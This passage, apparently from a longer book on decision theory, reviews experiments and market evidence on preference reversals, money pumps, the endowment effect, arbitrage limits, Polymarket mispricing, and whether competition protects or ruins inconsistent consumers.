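People can become more consistent without anyone exploiting them, so some of the improvement in these experiments may have had little to do with the pump. In 1971 Harold Lindman had people go through the same gambles six times. At first, the gambles with the highest average prices were not the ones people chose most often, but by the sixth time prices and choices agreed better. Werner Pommerehne and colleagues let people play one of their decisions for real and then repeat the whole experiment. Reversals became slightly less common the second time, but the difference could easily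 have been due to chance.

In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (2018), Kim and Hoffman showed 42 of their 77 participants how two bets turn out before asking them anything. The bets were a familiar pair, the P-bet with a $4 prize and the $-bet with a $16 prize. Kim and Hoffman played each bet ten times by drawing numbered balls from a bingo cage, while the participants wrote down the results. The other 35 participants saw no draws. Everyone then chose between the bets and went down a list of prices from $9.99 to zero, saying at each one whether they would sell.

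Among people who chose the P-bet and gave the two bets different prices, 9 of 16 reversed if they had seen no draws (56%), compared with 7 of 26 if they had (27%). Non-standard reversals were rare in both groups. Kim and Hoffman do not claim to have removed the phenomenon, because standard reversals were still more common than non-standard ones. (They had been more optimistic in 2015, when they called a draft *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*.)

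The draws seem to have raised the price people put on the P-bet, whereas in the money-pump experiments with Cherry and Shogren, people became more consistent mainly by lowering the price they put on the $-bet. In Kim and Hoffman's experiment, people who chose the P-bet priced the $-bet about the same on average whether or not they had seen the draws ($4.41 and $4.26), but those who had seen them priced the P-bet higher ($5.16, compared with $3.94).

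Kim and Hoffman suggest that people normally worry too much about the 1 in 36 chance of losing $1 on the P-bet, and that watching the draws corrects this. But the P-bet never pays more than $4, so even someone sure of winning couldn't sensibly value it at $5.16, and some of these prices must have been mistakes.

Part of the excess may come from participants who filled in the list backwards, agreeing to sell at low prices but not at high ones, because Kim and Hoffman recorded their price as $9.99. Excluding everyone with muddled answers did not change the general findings, but the high average is still a reason not to use reversals as the only measure of coherence. A person who asks $5 for a bet that can pay at most $4 will turn down $4.50 for it, which is plainly a bad decision, yet raising their price that high may be what stops them from reversing.

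It also matters when people see the results. Kim and Hoffman discuss a 2009 experiment by Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer in which people made decisions, played the bets, and then made more decisions. This increased non-standard reversals, in which people choose the $-bet but price it below the P-bet, perhaps because losing hurts more on a bet you own. People who keep lowering their price for a long shot can therefore replace one inconsistency with the opposite one.

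### What the money pumps did not test

The tests that followed these money pumps either compared people's prices with their choices or looked at prices alone. They left most of the axioms of expected utility theory untested.

A drop in preference reversals doesn't show that transitivity is an exception. A reversal looks like a circular preference, but wrong prices cause far more reversals than circular choices do, so people can stop reversing almost entirely without their choices becoming more transitive. To test transitivity itself, an experimenter would have to money-pump people and then ask them only to choose, without naming prices.

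Completeness is harder to test this way. Chu and Chu's participants had to put a price on every bet, and even someone who can't rank two bets can name a price for each. An experimenter could look for gaps in people's preferences by adding a small bonus to one of the bets and seeing whether they then prefer it. Continuity would be harder still to test, since it is most in doubt when one of the outcomes is something like sudden death, which nobody can offer in a laboratory.

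Independence would be the most informative axiom to test, because overpricing long shots has little to do with the choices people make in the Allais gambles. If people who had been pumped over P-bets and $-bets then violated independence less often, the simple rule about long shots would be unlikely to explain it. But the experiment would need a comparison group that played the gambles without being pumped, because repeated play alone might reduce violations. Kim and Hoffman cite Jason Harman and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2015), who found that the Allais pattern weakened when people learned about the gambles by playing them repeatedly, without being exploited or given a description of the odds.

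The budget choices that Dembo and colleagues gave to Californian students would also make a good test. The most common way of wasting money in those choices involved neither stated prices nor long shots. If it became less common after people were money-pumped, they would have learned something much broader than how to price a $-bet.

Chu and Chu called the effect lasting, but their experiment tested it on only two more pairs of bets, with the experimenter still ready to take people's money. Cherry and colleagues removed that threat for the hypothetical bets, which makes their result more impressive. Neither result shows what the same people would say about a $-bet a month later, when they no longer had the money pump in mind.

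## Whether ordinary market experience removes inconsistencies

People who fell for an experimenter's money pump could see what their inconsistency had cost them. People in ordinary markets rarely see this so clearly, partly because traders compete. If one trader makes $2 a round from someone's circular preferences, rivals can keep offering that person slightly better terms until no trader makes a profit. Loomes and colleagues note that competition therefore tends to eliminate money pumps even if consumers stay inconsistent.

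In most markets, people just see a price and find out whether they have bought or sold. Charles Plott's discovered preference hypothesis implies that, with practice, this feedback should be enough to make their choices consistent. Economists have tested this in laboratory auctions, which people can repeat many times in an hour, and at American sportscard shows, where some people have traded for years.

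### An auction that seemed to cure reversals

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in a second-price auction. The person who asked for the least sold the bet and received the second-lowest asking price. As with a random offer, people did best by asking for what the bet was worth to them. Everyone saw the results immediately and then repeated the auction.

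In the first round, standard preference reversals were more common than non-standard ones, as usual, whether or not real money was at stake. After five repetitions, people's asks mostly agreed with their choices, and standard reversals were no longer more common. Other people priced the bets individually against random offers instead of in an auction. Their results were similar at first but differed from the auction results by the fifth repetition, so practice at naming prices probably doesn't fully explain the change.

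If people were correcting their mistakes, though, both kinds of reversal should have become rarer. Loomes and colleagues point out that the total number of reversals fell less than the imbalance between the two kinds did.

Braga uses Grether and Plott's 1979 data to show that the lopsidedness also depends on how reversals are counted. Real money made standard reversals more common as a share of P-bet choices, but as a share of all choices (leaving out ties) they fell from 29% to 26%. A third method groups people by which bet they priced higher. With real money, 32% of those who priced the $-bet higher had chosen the P-bet, while 46% of those who priced the P-bet higher had chosen the $-bet. By this measure, the usual excess of standard reversals was absent even without a market.

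Monetary incentives may produce some of the consistency that economists attribute to markets. In *Preference Reversals: The Impact of Truth-Revealing Monetary Incentives*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-examined earlier experiments and found that, overall, people's choices and stated prices agree more when honest answers are rewarded with money. They can explain the remaining reversals as errors by people with stable preferences.

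### Following the price

People's asking prices might also come to agree with their choices because they copy the market price. *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) calls this shaping. Someone who isn't sure what a bet is worth to them may move their asking price toward the last price they saw, even though that price reflects only what other people asked.

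In a second-price auction, this drift can remove reversals without anyone becoming more rational. Suppose five people would all rather play the P-bet. For the $-bet they ask £2, £3, £5, £6 and £8. Their asks for the P-bet, which can't pay more than £4, run from £3 to £3.80 in steps of 20p. The three who ask the most for the $-bet are therefore making standard reversals. The second-lowest asks set the prices, at £3 for the $-bet and £3.20 for the P-bet.

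If everyone moves their asking price halfway to the last price after each round, by the sixth round nobody asks more than £3.16 for the $-bet or less than £3.19 for the P-bet. This removes all the reversals, even though nobody has learned anything about either bet.

With a different auction rule, the same habit would produce more preference reversals. If the middle ask sets the price, the $-bet sells for £5 and the P-bet for £3.40. Everyone's asks drift toward those prices, and by the sixth round all five people show preference reversals.

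Real people seem to be affected in this way, though not always strongly. Loomes and colleagues note that asks in Cox and Grether's auctions followed earlier prices. They also describe an experiment in which Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler auctioned coffee mugs in groups of ten people. In second-price auctions, buyers' bids rose and sellers' asks fell over time, so the two moved closer together. In ninth-price auctions, where the price comes from the other end of the range, bids fell and asks rose. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the pricing rule should not have mattered. But in auctions of sandwiches that might carry harmful bacteria, John List and Jason Shogren found only a small shaping effect, and none when people had fuller information.

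*Repeated Rounds with Price Feedback in Experimental Auction Valuation* gives another reason to doubt that seeing prices makes people more rational. It is an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by researchers who disagreed. They found that bidding repeatedly on the same item improved the results, but that seeing prices did not cause the improvement. In one auction, the researchers told bidders what the item was worth to them, so the best strategy was known, and seeing prices moved bidders further from it.

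### Prices from the middle

Loomes and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment to separate shaping from learning. They divided 175 students at the University of East Anglia into groups of five or seven. The $-bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the P-bet an 81% chance of £4. Each group bought and sold both bets in separate six-round auctions, and at the end everyone chose between the two bets.

The price was always the median bid or ask. Shaping would pull high and low bids toward the median but leave the median, and therefore the price, unchanged, so any change in price must have had another cause.

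In the first round, the typical trader valued the $-bet at £1.65 more when selling it than when buying it. By the sixth round the gap was 20p, small enough to be due to chance. For the P-bet it shrank from 38p to 15p. The average gap across all 175 people fell less than the gap in prices did, from £1.46 to 53p for the $-bet and from 60p to 40p for the P-bet. This is roughly what the market discipline hypothesis predicts, since losses should correct the bids that set prices and leave many others unchanged.

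Preference reversals were much more stubborn.

| Number of people out of 175 | Standard, round 1 | Standard, round 6 | Non-standard, round 1 | Non-standard, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Using buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

Total reversals went up slightly in both cases, from 59 to 61 and from 49 to 53. Reversals did become less lopsided with selling prices, but this may be a side effect of the shrinking gap between buying and selling values. The typical seller valued the $-bet at 1.62 times the P-bet in the first round and 1.27 times by the sixth. The typical buyer's ratio was 1.27 in both rounds. Sellers had stopped asking for extra money, and they ended up about as inconsistent as buyers had been throughout.

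People whose bids were close to the market price were no less likely to make standard reversals, although market discipline should affect them most. In the final round of selling, 29% of those whose bids were close to the price for both bets made these reversals, compared with 24% of everyone.

There is one hint that market experience reduces inconsistencies. In ten of the 33 groups, most people chose the P-bet. When these groups were selling, the $-bet had the higher price in all ten at first, but in only three by the end. When they were buying, though, the number of groups with a higher price for the $-bet rose from five to eight. Ten groups are too few to show whether either change was more than chance.

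The students chose between the bets only once, so more practice at choosing might have made their choices match their prices. Loomes and colleagues think this unlikely. When 89 people in another experiment chose between the same two bets three times, the number who chose the P-bet was 61, then 68, then 64. If prices stay the same, more P-bet choices mean more standard reversals.

A trader running a money pump could have sold the $-bet at the average buying price of all 175 students and bought back the P-bet at their average selling price. This would have made 44p a time in the first round and 46p in the sixth. (Those averages include students who preferred the $-bet and would have refused the swap.) By the sixth round, students were paying less for the $-bet, but they were also accepting less for the P-bet, which cancelled out the benefit.

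### When the learning goes too far

*Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies – and Creates New Ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) reports two experiments with repeated auctions. A little market experience removed the usual pattern of preference reversals, but the opposite pattern appeared when people kept trading.

Braga and colleagues found little sign that people were following prices, but strong evidence that they lowered their bids after bad outcomes. That could explain both halves of the result. A $-bet like the one above loses four times out of five. Someone who overprices it at first and lowers their price a little after each loss will at some point ask a price that fits their choices. If they keep lowering it, they will eventually underprice the bet. They already know the odds, so a loss gives them no reason to think the bet is worth less.

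An experimenter who stopped when prices and choices happened to agree would report that the market had made people consistent. This casts some doubt on the result after five repetitions in Cox and Grether's auctions. Agreement is better evidence of learning if it lasts as people keep trading. In the experiment with median prices, Loomes and colleagues did not play out the bets between rounds, so their students had no run of losses to react to. This may be why the students' prices for the $-bet did not overshoot in the same way.

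These studies disagree about how much people follow prices, but none supports the idea that trading gradually uncovers a fixed set of values. *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) also reports that people's valuations in repeated markets depend on context.

### Traders at sportscard shows

Students are still novices after an hour in an auction, so it makes sense to look at people who trade regularly. The best-known findings concern the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. When an experimenter randomly gives mugs to half a class and chocolate bars to the other half, then lets them swap, people tend to keep whatever they were given. Because the halves were chosen at random, they should like mugs equally well on average, so mugs should end up equally common in both.

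In a field experiment published in 2003, John List found that the difference between buying and selling values was smallest among the sportscard traders with the most experience. That fits the laboratory results, but it doesn't prove that trading was the cause, because people who hate parting with their possessions may give up trading cards.

Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, provide better evidence of a cause. They distinguished uncertainty about which item a person wants from uncertainty about trading itself, and suspected that the second mattered more. They required people to trade away what they had in a series of exchanges. When these people were later free to choose whether to swap, the endowment effect had disappeared.

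Engelmann and Hollard also discuss why real markets may not give people enough incentive to learn this. Nobody at a sportscard show has to trade, so someone who is nervous about swapping can go home with the cards they brought and may never find out that they missed a good deal.

### A gift of sportscards

In *The Market* (2004), List and the economist Daniel Millimet tested for a much broader effect, whether trading sportscards makes young people more consistent in their choices of snacks. In November 2000 they recruited 277 people aged 6 to 18 at an American shopping mall that was hosting a sportscard show. Each participant chose their favourite combination of juice boxes and bags of chips from each of 11 sheets of paper, and received the combination they had chosen on one of the sheets.

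Among young people who took part in the sportscard market, 66% made choices of juice and chips that satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), compared with 34% of those who did not take part. If the market caused this difference, its effect carried over to goods unrelated to sportscards. But young people who choose to spend their weekends trading cards may be different to begin with. The number of violations also fell by about half a violation for each extra year of age.

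List and Millimet therefore gave sportscards and memorabilia worth about $25 to some of the young people who had never traded. Whether someone received a gift depended on the hour they took part. The researchers had asked the dealers beforehand what they would want to buy, and they told the recipients they could sell or trade the gifts. The following June, they invited everyone back to make similar choices about gum and candy bars.

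Among those who came back, the 40 who had received a gift and traded averaged 2.85 violations of GARP, while the 23 who had received no gift and stayed out of the market averaged 3.78. If trading had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in three.

The comparison also leaves out ten people who did not take part as planned. Eight had joined the market without a gift, and they averaged only 2.50 violations. Two had received gifts but never traded, and they averaged 5.00. Excluding these ten makes the group without gifts look worse and the group with gifts look better. With them included, the averages are 2.95 with gifts and 3.45 without, so the difference shrinks by almost half. Only a third of the people in these two groups came back.

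List and Millimet put more weight on estimates that adjust for age and sex, in which taking part in the market reduces violations by about 1.3, but these also leave out the ten. When they relied only on the difference the gifts made, the estimated reduction fell to 0.6 or 0.7, with a margin of error of about four violations either way.

The changes in violations show a similar pattern. Violations fell by 1.93 among those who traded their gifts and rose by 0.09 among those who had no gift and stayed out, but they fell by 4.00 among the eight who joined without a gift. The average fall was about 1.6 among everyone who received a gift and about 1.0 among everyone who did not.

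In *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (2005), List and Millimet calculated the smallest and largest effects consistent with the data, whatever those ten people would have done in other circumstances. If everyone had market experience, the share who improved would rise by between 6.4 and 36.9 percentage points. The share with no violations could fall by as much as 1.6 points or rise by as much as 29.0.

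The first of these ranges excludes zero, which List and Millimet regard as robust evidence that markets teach rationality. However, the ranges don't allow for chance in who came back. When they do, the first runs from a fall of 13.0 points to a rise of 54.4, and the second from a fall of 21.0 to a rise of 46.7.

One trip to the dealers may not be enough to remove inconsistencies. The 19 people who received gifts and became regular traders reduced their violations by 3.58, compared with 0.43 for the 21 who only traded what they had been given. But becoming a regular trader wasn't random, even though the gifts were, so this comparison has the same weakness as the original one.

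The published version, List and Millimet (2008), draws on more than 800 people and again finds that markets promote consistent choice. It makes a narrower claim, calling consistent preferences "one specific form" of rationality. GARP is a fairly easy test, and the snack experiment included no choices between gambles, so even a large improvement would not show that markets bring people closer to expected utility.

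### Inconsistent buyers, sensible prices

List and Millimet also asked whether inconsistent people make a market work badly. They set up four markets, each with 12 professional dealers as sellers and 12 buyers aged 12 to 14 who had taken part in the snack experiment. The buyers in two of the markets had made many GARP violations, and those in the other two had made few.

Participants traded baseball cards that the researchers had drawn moustaches on, so that the cards would be worthless to anyone else. Each buyer received a private note of the most they should pay for a card, and each seller a note of the least they should accept. Buyers kept the difference between their figure and the price. With these figures, standard theory predicts seven sales at $13 to $14 each. The markets ran for five ten-minute periods.

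| Buyers | Average price, first period | Average price, last period | Sales, first period | Sales, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to trading, few violations | $16.75 | $14.00 | 4 | 6 |
| New to trading, many violations | $18.00 | $13.71 | 2 | 7 |
| Experienced, few violations | $11.50 | $13.13 | 2 | 8 |
| Experienced, many violations | $14.75 | $13.07 | 4 | 7 |

By the end, all four markets were close to the prediction. In the first period, the inexperienced buyers with many violations made $1 in total while the dealers made $18, but by the fifth period the buyers made $15 and the dealers $16. Experience seems to have helped buyers more than consistency did, although it is hard to be sure with only one market of each kind.

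An economist who saw only the final prices could not have told which buyers were inconsistent. But the experiment made this result likely, because the researchers told the buyers what each card was worth to them. A buyer with inconsistent preferences about juice and chips can still see that $13 is less than $16. In real markets, people have to supply their own valuations, and the overpricing of $-bets is an error in such valuations.

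### Mistakes about trading and mistakes about value

Loomes and colleagues suggest why market experience narrows the gap between buying and selling values but has little effect on preference reversals. Part of the gap comes from people haggling out of habit. In an auction, this only makes them miss good trades, a mistake they can notice and correct. The rest may come from a dislike of giving things up, which may weaken as repeatedly buying and selling the same thing makes owning it feel less special.

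People can understand how an auction works and still price a $-bet by starting from its prize. The auction price shows them what other people will pay, but not whether their own price is consistent with the choices they would make.

If this is right, other mistakes about value should survive in markets too, and there is some evidence that they do. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people how much they would have to be paid to listen to an annoying sound. Arbitrary numbers influenced the answers, and the influence persisted through repeated auctions in which the people who asked for the least had to listen to the sound.

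In 2002 List found that professional sportscard dealers also show a pattern called "more is less", valuing a bundle below a smaller bundle that it contains. For example, someone might offer less for ten good cards and three worn ones than they would have offered for the ten good cards alone. So even a long career trading something does not guarantee consistent valuations of it.

The young people in the snack experiment don't fit this division. They chose between juice and chips without haggling or giving up anything they owned, so learning how to trade should not have helped. If the gifts of sportscards did make them more consistent, they must have learned something more general than how markets work, so the uncertainty about the gifts' effect matters a great deal.

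## Whether arbitrage and competition remove inconsistent agents or profit from them

Market prices can look sensible even if one trader still overprices every $-bet. Better-informed traders may bring the price of the bet back to a reasonable level, or the person who overprices it may lose so much money that their opinion stops affecting the price. Alchian and Friedman thought competition dealt with badly run firms in the second way. So a market might correct prices, or move wealth away from inconsistent people, without making those people more consistent.

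### Sensible markets with random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in an auction experiment with computer programs that made random bids and offers. Each buying program was assigned a value for the item, and each selling program a cost. The only rule was that programs could not buy above their value or sell below their cost. That was enough for the market to capture close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Prices also moved toward the level where supply equals demand, though they varied more than they do when people trade.

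A small example shows why the programs do so well. Suppose three buyers value a card at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $2, $5 and $9. The best result is for the first two buyers to buy from the first two sellers, for a total gain of $11. The total falls if the $4 buyer gets one of those cards. But a program that bids at random between zero and $4 will outbid one that bids at random between zero and $10 only one time in five. And since the rule forbids losses, no trade can reduce the total gain by itself.

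These programs have no preferences and do not learn, so we can infer very little about them from the market's success. The same caution applies to List and Millimet's markets of inconsistent young buyers.

Random traders don't always do this well. In Gode and Sunder's auction, programs that had not yet traded could keep drawing new bids. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without those extra draws, the rule against losses no longer makes the market efficient, and traders who learn do much better than random ones. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, concludes that only some market outcomes depend on how intelligent the traders are. So before crediting a good result to the traders' intelligence, an economist should check whether random traders would have achieved it too.

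Averages can mislead in the same way. Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) describes a model in which some workers plan their savings perfectly, some keep whatever saving rate their employer sets, and some spend all they earn. Employers choose a sensible default rate, and the government taxes workers to pay for pensions. Whatever the mix of workers, average spending then does not drop at retirement, just as if everyone had planned for it. The difference would show only in data on individuals, many of whom would retire with no savings of their own.

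### Why arbitrage is limited

A trader who runs a money pump needs almost no money and takes no risk. But *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that almost all real arbitrage is risky and requires capital, and that a fairly small number of specialists do it with other people's money.

Suppose a fund pays $90 for a share that it correctly thinks is worth $100, and the price then falls to $75. The share is now an even better buy, but the fund's investors see a loss and ask for their money back. The fund has to sell at $75, which pushes the price down further. Arbitrage can therefore fail just when prices are furthest from what the shares are worth.

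In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how much arbitrage reduces predictable profits in the stock market. They collected 97 patterns that academic studies had used to predict which shares would do well. Compared with the original data, the profit from trading on a pattern was 26% lower between the end of the study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. Some of the patterns were probably flukes, but McLean and Pontiff reasoned that flukes could explain at most 26 points of the decline. They attributed the other 32 to investors who had read the research.

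Later work makes that last step less certain. Trading strategies that a computer found by searching through company data lost about half their profits as well, though no journal had published them. Either way, a good part of the profit survived. It was larger among shares that are hard to trade or unusually risky, as Shleifer and Vishny would expect. (A predictable profit isn't proof that any investor is incoherent, because it may be a reward for taking risk.)

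Arbitrageurs also have to suspect there is something to exploit. *Unrealized arbitrage opportunities in naive equilibria with non-Bayesian belief processes* considers a market in which some people update their beliefs slightly wrongly but everyone assumes that everyone else updates correctly. Traders can then miss chances to profit from the mistakes.

### Contracts that should add up to a dollar

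Mispricing is easier to spot in a prediction market than in shares, because some of the market's prices have to add up to a known total. On Polymarket, a large online prediction market, people buy "yes" and "no" contracts about future events. A contract pays $1 if it is right and nothing otherwise. A "yes" and a "no" on the same question should therefore cost $1 together, and so should one "yes" on each candidate in an election. If the full set costs 95 cents, anyone who buys it is sure to make 5 cents.

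Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined 17,218 questions that Polymarket settled between April 2024 and April 2025. On 7,051 of them, the prices of "yes" and "no" did not sum to $1 at some point. They estimated that traders made $39.6 million from this and similar mismatches. The most successful account made $2.0 million, and the top ten made about a fifth of the total. One user bought both "yes" and "no" for less than two cents each and made $58,983 on that single trade.

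Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 for the same period, mostly because they defined arbitrage more strictly. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases made up to about an hour apart and let traders leave out unlikely candidates. But news can change prices within an hour, so someone who buys "yes" at 10:00 and "no" at 10:50 has taken a risk. Gebele and colleagues required traders to assemble the whole set within ten minutes, or within seconds if they used a Polymarket tool for converting contracts. They also left out "yes" and "no" pairs on a single question, but those account for only $10.6 million of the larger estimate.

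The conversion tool allows a test of Shleifer and Vishny's argument. In an election with three candidates, A, B and C, a "no" on A plus a "no" on B always pays the same as a dollar plus a "yes" on C. Polymarket lets traders turn the first bundle into the second at once, but not the second into the first. Traders who spot a mismatch in the other direction generally have to buy a full set and wait for the result. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 spells of mispricing in the direction traders can profit from immediately and 2,098 in the other. The same logic links the prices in both directions, so the difference is probably due to traders not wanting to tie up their money.

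Competition has also made arbitrage much less profitable. The typical profit on a conversion was about $1 until July 2024 and had fallen to about 8 cents by early 2026.

Opportunities can also be very brief. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 75 million snapshots of the orders for 173 basketball games. They found seven usable mismatches between the two sides of a single question, with a median length of 3.6 seconds, about the shortest they could detect. They also found 290 mismatches between related questions, such as a team being priced as more likely to win by a wide margin than to win at all. In about three quarters of these cases, there were only enough contracts on offer for a trader to buy about 15.

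Arbitrage keeps these prices fairly consistent, but it does not seem to help the people who trade at them much. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades. Contracts bought for less than 10 cents lost 19 cents for every dollar spent, but that figure depends heavily on a few popular events and could be due to chance. Counting each question equally gives a loss of 6 cents, which is more certain, while counting each event equally, however many questions it contains, gives a gain of 4 cents. The losses appeared among accounts at every level of experience, and the accounts that had bought the most long shots tended to keep buying them.

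Buying long shots at a loss can be coherent, because an expected-utility maximiser can enjoy risk. But it resembles the overpricing of $-bets, and these traders had years of real prices and losses to learn from.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) shows how prices can be accurate even when most traders trade poorly. In the month before the 2024 American election, prices on the exchange Kalshi were more accurate than every poll-based forecast of the presidential race. People who traded only once lost 55.9% of their money, while those who made more than 5,000 trades gained 1.5%. These frequent traders were 0.2% of users but did 79% of the trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a similar concentration on Polymarket, where the top 1% of accounts supplied 79.2% of the money.

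The one-time traders had put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, so they would have done much better if she had won. One election isn't enough evidence that such people always lose, but it does show that they had little influence on the price, just as Ann and Dee had none in the auction where only Ben's bid mattered.

### Whose money lasts

If active traders keep winning money from everyone else, they might eventually own nearly all of it. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out in theory when this happens. Their main result concerns complete markets, where people can buy a contract on anything that might happen. There, only patience and beliefs determine whether someone's share of the wealth shrinks to nothing. Among equally patient people, the market favours those who update correctly on evidence and started out thinking the truth was possible.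 Among these, it favours those who had fewer possibilities to rule out.

Suppose Ada and Bo bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ada believes this, but Bo thinks the coin is fair. They are equally patient, and each divides their money between heads and tails according to their beliefs, which is the best strategy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Each time the coin lands heads, the ratio of Ada's wealth to Bo's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Each time it lands tails, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 100 tosses with 60 heads it has grown by a factor of

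1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

and after 1,000 tosses with 600 heads, by more than 500 million.

Bo is ruined by a wrong belief about the coin, even though Bo's preferences are coherent and violate no axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose a third trader, Cy, bets and saves exactly as Ada does but has the professor's circular preferences about job titles. Cy will keep up with Ada forever unless Cy meets a corrupt dean, so selection in this market removes Bo, who is coherent, and leaves Cy, who is not.

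Blume and Easley's theorem does not rule this out, because it compares only people who maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs. Some violations of the axioms would probably have the same effect as a wrong belief. A person who always bets as though a 60% chance were 50% will end up like Bo, whatever they say they believe. Other violations cost nothing until somebody offers the right series of trades. The gambler who paid to move Yudkowsky's switch back and forth lost two pennies, which a little extra saving would make up for.

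Even when selection works, it can be slow. If Bo thought the chance of heads was 58%, Ada would need about 2,400 tosses instead of 100 to get 7.5 times further ahead. Most people don't make that many large bets in a lifetime.

Real markets are also incomplete, since nobody sells contracts on most of what could happen to a person. Blume and Easley show that their conclusions can fail in such markets, and that people's attitudes to risk may affect who survives. Coury finds that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, at least some of which never converge on the truth.

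### Sellers who undercut one another

Competition can ruin inconsistent people only if somebody can take their money, and competition among sellers can prevent that. Laibson imagines a person who would pay $10 million for an apple because they think eating it will save their life. This mistake costs them almost nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they believe that only one farmer's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge them far more.

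In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) study people whose preferences change over time in a competitive economy. These people may have any preferences that are time-separable, which roughly means that the value of Tuesday's dinner doesn't depend on what they ate on Monday. They may also be completely wrong about how they will behave in future. Laibson and Yariv prove that, in equilibrium, nobody makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

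Laibson's lecture includes an example with three days of spending, restated here in dollars. Nell has $300 for the first day, $200 for the second and $100 for the third. On any day, she cares half as much about each later day as about the present one. On the first day she therefore cares equally about the second and third, and would like to spend the same on both. When the second day comes, she cares twice as much about it as about the third and wants to move money back to it, which she didn't foresee on the first day.

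| Nell's spending money | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| With one trader, after the first swap | $291 | $146 | $146 |
| With one trader, after the second swap | $291 | $184 | $92 |
| With competing traders, after the first swap | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| With competing traders, after the second swap | $300 | $200 | $100 |

A trader with no rivals can keep about $17 from the first swap and $16 from the second. Nell accepts both and ends up with less money for every day. But if there are other traders, one can arrange the first swap for $10, and another for $5, and still make a profit. They keep undercutting one another until the swap is free. The same happens with the second swap, and Nell ends up back where she started, with all her money.

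Nell's preferences have not changed. This is a problem for two arguments that, as Laibson explains, economists have used to dismiss inconsistent consumers. One is that money pumps will bankrupt such people, so they won't matter to the economy. The other is that money pumps are rare, so the preferences that make them possible must be rare too. If competition protects people like Nell, they will not go bankrupt or have any losses to learn from, and money pumps will be rare even if such people are common.

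Being safe from a money pump is also only modest protection. Suppose Nell starts with $250, $200 and $150. Trading in a competitive market, she again ends up with $300, $200 and $100. She has lost no money overall, but on each of the three days she prefers what she started with.

The theorem doesn't cover circular preferences like the professor's, because it assumes that a person's preferences at any one moment are time-separable, meaning that they add up across days in an orderly way. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition that protects people whose tastes change when their preferences are not time-separable. The theorem also requires low trading costs. Yariv and Laibson's *Safety in Markets* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, considers markets with transaction costs and finds that money pumps are then plausible only against people who mispredict their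 own behaviour. Similarly, in Laibson's example, even a single trader could make nothing from Nell if she knew that she would change her mind, although her preferences would be no more consistent over time.

Undercutting also works badly when customers judge products poorly. In one model that Laibson describes, people misjudge each product's value by a random amount that follows a bell curve. Increasing the number of competing firms from 10 to 1,000 then cuts profit margins only by about half. If the errors are instead spread evenly over a fixed range, margins fall to a hundredth of their original level.

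### Customers who don't expect to pay

Some gym members are rather like Nell. In a 2006 paper, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed three years of records on 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members on a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They were paying more than $17 a visit, though they could have bought a ten-visit pass for $10 a visit. On average, they missed out on $600 in savings over their membership.

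Members on monthly contracts also paid more than annual members for the option to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is overconfidence, in which people overestimate how often they will go and how promptly they will cancel if they don't.

Some of them may have known what they were doing. *Behavioral Theories II*, a textbook chapter, points out that having to pay $10 at the door makes it easier to find an excuse to stay at home. A flat fee could therefore be a sensible way to make yourself exercise. That might explain why people choose the monthly contract, but not why they take so long to cancel it.

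Other customers give too little attention to part of the price. Laibson once looked up the cheapest printer on a manufacturer's website. It cost $29.99, but the ink for four years of normal use would have cost $2,400. In a survey Laibson cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the price of ink per page.

Experiments on eBay show that sellers can profit from bidders who pay different amounts for the same item depending on how the price is split between the bid and shipping. In 80 auctions, items with free shipping brought in $7.54, while those with a $3.99 shipping charge brought in $10.14 including the charge. Bidders who cared only about the total would have lowered their bids to make up for the shipping. In a later set of 76 iPod auctions, adding a dollar to the shipping charge raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at checkout, and by 66 cents when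 it appeared at the top of the page.

In 2006, Xavier Gabaix and Laibson explained why a rival may not expose such charges and win the customers. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide. Three quarters of customers don't foresee the extra charges and pay $80 a year in fees. The rest avoid the fees, but the effort is as bad for them as paying $20. Fees bring in an average of $60 per customer, so competition pushes the account's annual price down to $40.

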